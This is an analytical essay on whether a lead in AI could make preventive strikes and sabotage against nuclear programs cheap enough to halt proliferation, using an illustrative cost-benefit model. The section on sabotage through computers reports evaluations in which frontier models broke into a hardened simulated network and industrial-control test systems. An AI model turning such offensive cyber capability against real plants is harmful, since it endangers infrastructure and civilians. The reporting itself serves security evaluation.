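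The leaders of a hedging state may not have decided whether to build a bomb, and may not know what they would do after an election, a lost war or an air raid. Surveillance can't reveal a decision they haven't made. Once they did decide, AI could give earlier warning, for example by detecting that a plant had begun enriching uranium to a higher level. If the state already had a large stock of partly enriched uranium, that warning might leave only weeks to act. An AI leader that wanted more time would have to threaten hedging states before they decided, including some that would never have built a bomb.

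## Whether AI could make preventive strikes cheap enough

The United States chose not to attack North Korea's reactor in 1994 because a war might have followed, so better detection would not have changed its decision. To stop every nuclear program, an AI leader would also need its attacks to succeed more often (a higher s in the attack rule) and bring less harm on itself (a lower C). AI could greatly reduce some parts of C, but the hardest to reduce are retaliation and the response of powerful protectors, which have kept most proliferators safe in the past.

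### Target selection in the wars with Iran

The American campaign that began on February 28, 2026, is the best-documented use of AI in a large air war. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and which included Anthropic's language model Claude. Before the war, the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Maven also recommends a weapon for each target, taking into account weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

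American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force officer. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, who said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in earlier exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of these claims come from the military or unnamed officials, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign fought without AI.

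An attacker doesn't need 1,000 targets a day to bomb a nuclear program. Inspectors described only sixteen main nuclear facilities in Iraq after 1991. Speed matters more against the forces that protect a program, such as air defenses and missile launchers, which are numerous and often mobile.

Speed also doesn't correct outdated information. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and cites press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Money.bg, a Bulgarian site that summarized American reporting, the military had used old coordinates, although public satellite images show the school had been separate from a neighboring military site since about 2017. The Pentagon has not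 released its findings, and people working from the same coordinates could have made the same mistake without AI. In a strike on a nuclear program, a similar error could kill civilians and leave the real plant intact.

By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet Iran's most highly enriched uranium was still missing. AI had helped American forces work through the targets they knew about, but they could not find the few dozen cylinders holding the uranium just by adding more buildings to the list.

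Much less is known about AI in the war of June 2025. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said in November 2026 that Iran's enemies had used AI in both wars, but Iran has an interest in saying so. Israel had for years used AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza, so it probably used similar tools against Iran in 2025.

### Aircraft, munitions and buried sites

AI can make an attack safer for the people who carry it out. The Washington Institute reports that, according to the head of the US Air Force's special operations command, AI cut the time needed to warn aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Drones that fly themselves could remove the crews altogether, so the AI leader would lose only money when a defender shot one down.

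The leader would still have to build the drones and bombs. Better software could help it waste fewer munitions, but it would still be limited to the munitions that had been made. AI may eventually speed up the factories too, but new production lines take longer to set up than new targeting software, so a lead in AI would increase the bomb stockpile only after a delay.

Buried plants are a harder problem because, although AI can help planners choose where to aim, it does not change how much rock lies above the target. A state that expects AI-guided strikes can also dig deeper from the start.

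An attacker that can't destroy a buried plant can try to keep it closed by collapsing the entrances and striking again whenever someone starts to dig. AI would make monitoring the site cheaper, but constant American surveillance of Isfahan has reportedly not put the uranium there out of Iran's reach. Keeping a site closed for years would be more like a permanent air campaign than a single raid, and each new strike would risk retaliation.

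### Sabotage through computers

Sabotage avoids most of these problems if the attacker can get into the plant's computers. The Stuxnet worm interfered with the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, making them spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them within months and never stopped producing enriched uranium.

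Even a short delay can be worthwhile if the attacker loses little by causing it. In the first section's example, each year of delay was worth 5 to the attacker. That would not justify an air raid, but it could justify a cyberattack like Stuxnet, which killed nobody and did not start a war.

AI could make this kind of attack much easier to prepare. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no weakness planted for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168,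 compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its computers but had no human or AI defenders to respond. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and one of the network's security features. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

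Other tests come closer to industrial machinery. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight goals the consultancy Booz Allen set for attacks on real factory equipment in its laboratory. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, which a careful operator can protect. The security company Irregular found a clearer limit in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

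A secret enrichment plant would probably be harder to sabotage than any of these test networks. Its operators can keep it off the internet, so the attacker needs a person or a supplier to carry the code inside. The attacker may also not know what equipment the plant contains. The makers of Stuxnet knew which type of centrifuge Iran was using, so they could test the code on that type, and reportedly did. After taking over the plant's computers, the attacker still has to break the machines, and operators who notice strange behavior can shut the plant down and inspect it.

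The leader's advantage in sabotage may not last either. AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months. A proliferator could use these downloadable models to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. AI might let a leader sabotage programs more often and at little risk, but the leader would have to keep finding new ways in, and a state that repaired its plant each time would still make progress.

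### Retaliation and missile defense

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 even though its attackers had help from AI. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that used the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The war might have gone worse for the attackers without AI, and a much larger lead in AI could produce better results. Large numbers of drones might hunt mobile launchers more thoroughly than any air force does now. But the attacker needs to destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons. Suppose 1,000 guns can reach Seoul and the attacker destroys 95% of them within an hour. Fifty guns would remain, and a city of more than nine million people would have been under fire for an hour. A handful of surviving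 missiles or mines can also keep merchant ships out of a strait.

Missile defense could gain more from AI, because defenders have only minutes to tell warheads from decoys and debris and to decide which interceptors to fire. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a missile, a defender can fire two to raise the chance to 96%. If better tracking gave one interceptor a 96% chance, the defender could fire one at each missile and its stock would last twice as long. That would matter, given how many interceptors the United States used in 2025. But the system would still need radars, and Iran destroyed at least one in 2026.

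Retaliation also depends on the attacker's aims, so an AI leader might try to keep its strikes limited, like those of 2025. But the greater its military advantage, the harder it would be to convince the target that a raid on a nuclear plant was not the start of an attempt to overthrow the government. A lead in AI could therefore make retaliation more likely as well as less effective.

### Political damage and protectors

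Voters may accept a war more easily when few of their own soldiers die, so attacks that are safer for the attacker could lower the political part of C. But voters may still punish a government for the war's other effects, as Trump and Vance both think American voters probably did in November 2026. AI has not clearly reduced civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. If an AI leader bombed a state and then found no nuclear program there, other governments would have good reason to doubt its next warning.

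A nuclear-armed protector deters an attack even if it will probably stay out of the fighting, because even a small chance of nuclear war is a serious risk. AI would remove this chance only if it let the leader disarm the protector. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI will not reliably make this possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. An interview by Luisa Rodriguez with two security researchers gives Russia as an example of nuclear deterrence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russians care about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

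Protection also requires a protector that cares enough about its client to fight for it. Russia and China did not fight for Iran, so an AI leader would not face this danger everywhere.

### The attack rule with an AI leader

The table uses the first section's example, in which L was 100 and C was 80. It divides C into parts and shows how a lead in AI might change them. All the numbers are invented. In the last column, a protector creates a 5% risk of a war that would do 2,000 units of harm to the leader, which adds 100 to C.

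| | No AI lead | AI leader, no protector | AI leader, nuclear-armed protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, crews and munitions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Retaliation by the target | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Political and economic damage | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk of war with the protector | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total C | 80 | 45 | 145 |
| Chance that a strike works, s | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Confidence needed to attack | 1.33 (no attack) | 0.50 | 1.61 (no attack) |

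Without a protector, the target is no longer safe, because the leader now attacks when it thinks a program is at least 50% likely. If AI had raised s to 0.9 but left C at 80, the leader would have needed 89% confidence. In the previous section, warnings from the better detection system were right 84% of the time, so a leader that needs 89% confidence would not act on such a warning alone. A leader that needs 50% would bomb every state the system flagged, and about one in six of them would have no program. If C fell further, to 25, the leader would need only 28% confidence and would also act on warnings from the weaker system, which are wrong about two times in three.

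With the protector, the proliferator escapes again, although the strike itself is just as likely to succeed. The leader would attack only if it could get the risk of war below 2.25%, the point at which C reaches 90 (45 + 0.0225 × 2,000). At a risk of 1%, C would be 65 and the leader would need 72% confidence. The decision depends on small differences in a probability that nobody can measure. A leader that puts the risk at 1% when it is 5% could launch a strike it should have avoided.

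These results assume that a successful strike ends the program. If it only delays the program, each year of delay is worth 5 to the leader. With s at 0.9 and C at 45, a strike must delay the program by more than ten years to be worthwhile. A two-year delay, the later American estimate for the 2025 strikes, is worth 9 (0.9 × 5 × 2), so C would have to be below 9. The leader would also have to attack about ten times to hold the program back for twenty years. Under the rule, a C low enough to justify destroying a program once may be far too high to justify the repeated strikes needed to keep a determined state from ever getting the bomb.

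### Whether threats could replace strikes

An AI leader might rarely need to attack. If other states believed the leader could find and destroy a nuclear program at little risk, most would gain nothing by starting one, as in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* model. The leader could also demand inspections before using force, which would let innocent states clear themselves. Most states, unlike Iraq in 2003, have no long record of deceiving inspectors.

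This is the best argument that AI superiority could prevent nuclear proliferation without many wars. It requires every state that might build a bomb to believe both the leader's threat and its promise to leave disarmed states alone. The promise is harder to make credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that good behavior now is weak evidence of restraint later, since the country would be much less constrained once it had its advantage and later governments might have different aims. They are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure that such an advantage is possible or would last, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

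A middling lead could be worse than either none or an overwhelming one. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models how an advantage for attackers affects the welfare of states. A very large advantage makes war likely, but the war tends to be short and less destructive. When the advantage is intermediate, states must spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that occur are longer and larger. An AI leader strong enough to be tempted to strike, but not to prevent retaliation, would be in this intermediate position. The 2026 war with Iran looks more like this case than like a quick victory.

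### Building before the lead arrives

The threat may also come too late, because an AI lead grows over years and other states can see it coming. As in Spaniel's model of the early Cold War, a state may build a bomb while its rival is still too weak to stop it.

Suppose a strike would bring the leader 60 units of benefit and 80 units of harm today, but the harm falls by 8 units a year as its AI improves. The strike becomes worthwhile after two and a half years. A state that needs ten years to build a bomb has no reason to start, since the leader will be able to stop it. A hedging state that needs only one year can still finish before a strike becomes worthwhile if it starts at once. A growing lead therefore discourages new programs but gives the most advanced hedgers a reason to build soon.

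The AI leader could try to keep its progress secret so that other states don't rush to build a bomb, but a secret capability wouldn't deter them from starting programs. Revealing its strength early enough to discourage new programs would also warn the hedgers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that political leaders act on what they believe about AI, even when they are wrong. A government could therefore rush to build a bomb for fear of AI-guided strikes that later turn out to be impossible.

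AI superiority can also make more states want the bomb. In the second section's example, a state with a conventional strength of 0.8 had no reason to build, because the bomb was worth less to it than the program's cost of 30. If its adversary's AI reduces the state's relative strength to 0.6, the bomb is worth 40 to it. The adversary would still lose 58 by attacking, more than the 50 it would lose if the state got the bomb, so the state builds. If the state's strength falls to 0.4, the bomb is worth 60 to it, but the adversary would now lose only 42 by attacking, so it would attack. A declining state can therefore pass through a period when it wants the bomb and can still get it, but it must finish before its strength falls below 0.5.

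For such states, the bomb would be one of the few weapons that AI might not make obsolete. If Fearon is right, even a country with far stronger conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. His argument is meant to calm fears of AI dominance, but it also implies that states without nuclear weapons lack this protection.

### When leaders choose preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a framework for judging when such pressures lead to war. It covers attacks meant to protect or prevent a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), not attacks on nuclear programs, and defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the framework's four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well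 preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Two of these variables correspond closely to s and C. The other two help determine L, and an AI leader could reasonably see them in opposite ways. Another state's small arsenal would not take away the leader's advantage in technology or wealth, and a leader that expects to stay far ahead may feel able to deter one more nuclear state, much as American officials expected to deter China in 1964. But a bomb would limit what the leader could force that state to do. A leader used to getting its way might see this as a large loss, especially if it already regarded the state as an enemy.

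Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The risk is greatest, in their view, when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and believe the first state to get it will stay ahead. An AI leader that attacked nuclear programs would also be a strong state defending an advantage, so their finding gives some reason to expect it to consider force. The comparison is loose, because most of the states best able to build AGI have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, while the states an AI leader would want to stop from getting nuclear weapons often have neither.

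The AI leader could also become a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. A weak proliferator could hardly sabotage the leader alone, but its protector might, and other powerful states would have a reason to help if they feared being next. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading out and hardening data centers so that attacks are less likely to work, much as proliferators have done with their enrichment plants.

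### Allies the leader would not bomb

An AI leader that wanted to stop every program would also have to stop its allies. If the United States were the leader, South Korea or Japan could decide to build a bomb, and an American air raid on either is hard to imagine. In the attack rule, an ally's bomb might have an L of only 20, so a strike with a 90% chance of success would be worth at most 18, while C would include the end of the alliance.

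The leader would have to rely on pressure, as the United States did with Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s. AI could add to that pressure, because an ally whose army and economy ran on the leader's models would have a lot to lose if the leader cut it off. Better missile defense would also make the leader's promise of protection more valuable and the ally's own bomb less necessary.

The same dependence could lead an ally to seek the bomb. A country that relies on the leader for both software and defense may worry about what happens after the leader's next election. It may also suspect that a leader with self-piloting aircraft no longer needs bases on its territory. Pressure may also fail against an ally that can defend itself, as it did with Israel in the 1960s. An ally that resisted pressure would have a better chance of getting the bomb than any of the leader's enemies, since the leader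 would not attack it and would probably deter others from doing so.

Secret sabotage is a possible middle course, because an ally that could not identify the saboteur would have nobody to blame. But such sabotage can be exposed, as Stuxnet was after it spread beyond Natanz. If an ally traced an attack to the leader, it would have a new reason to want its own weapons rather than rely on the leader's goodwill.
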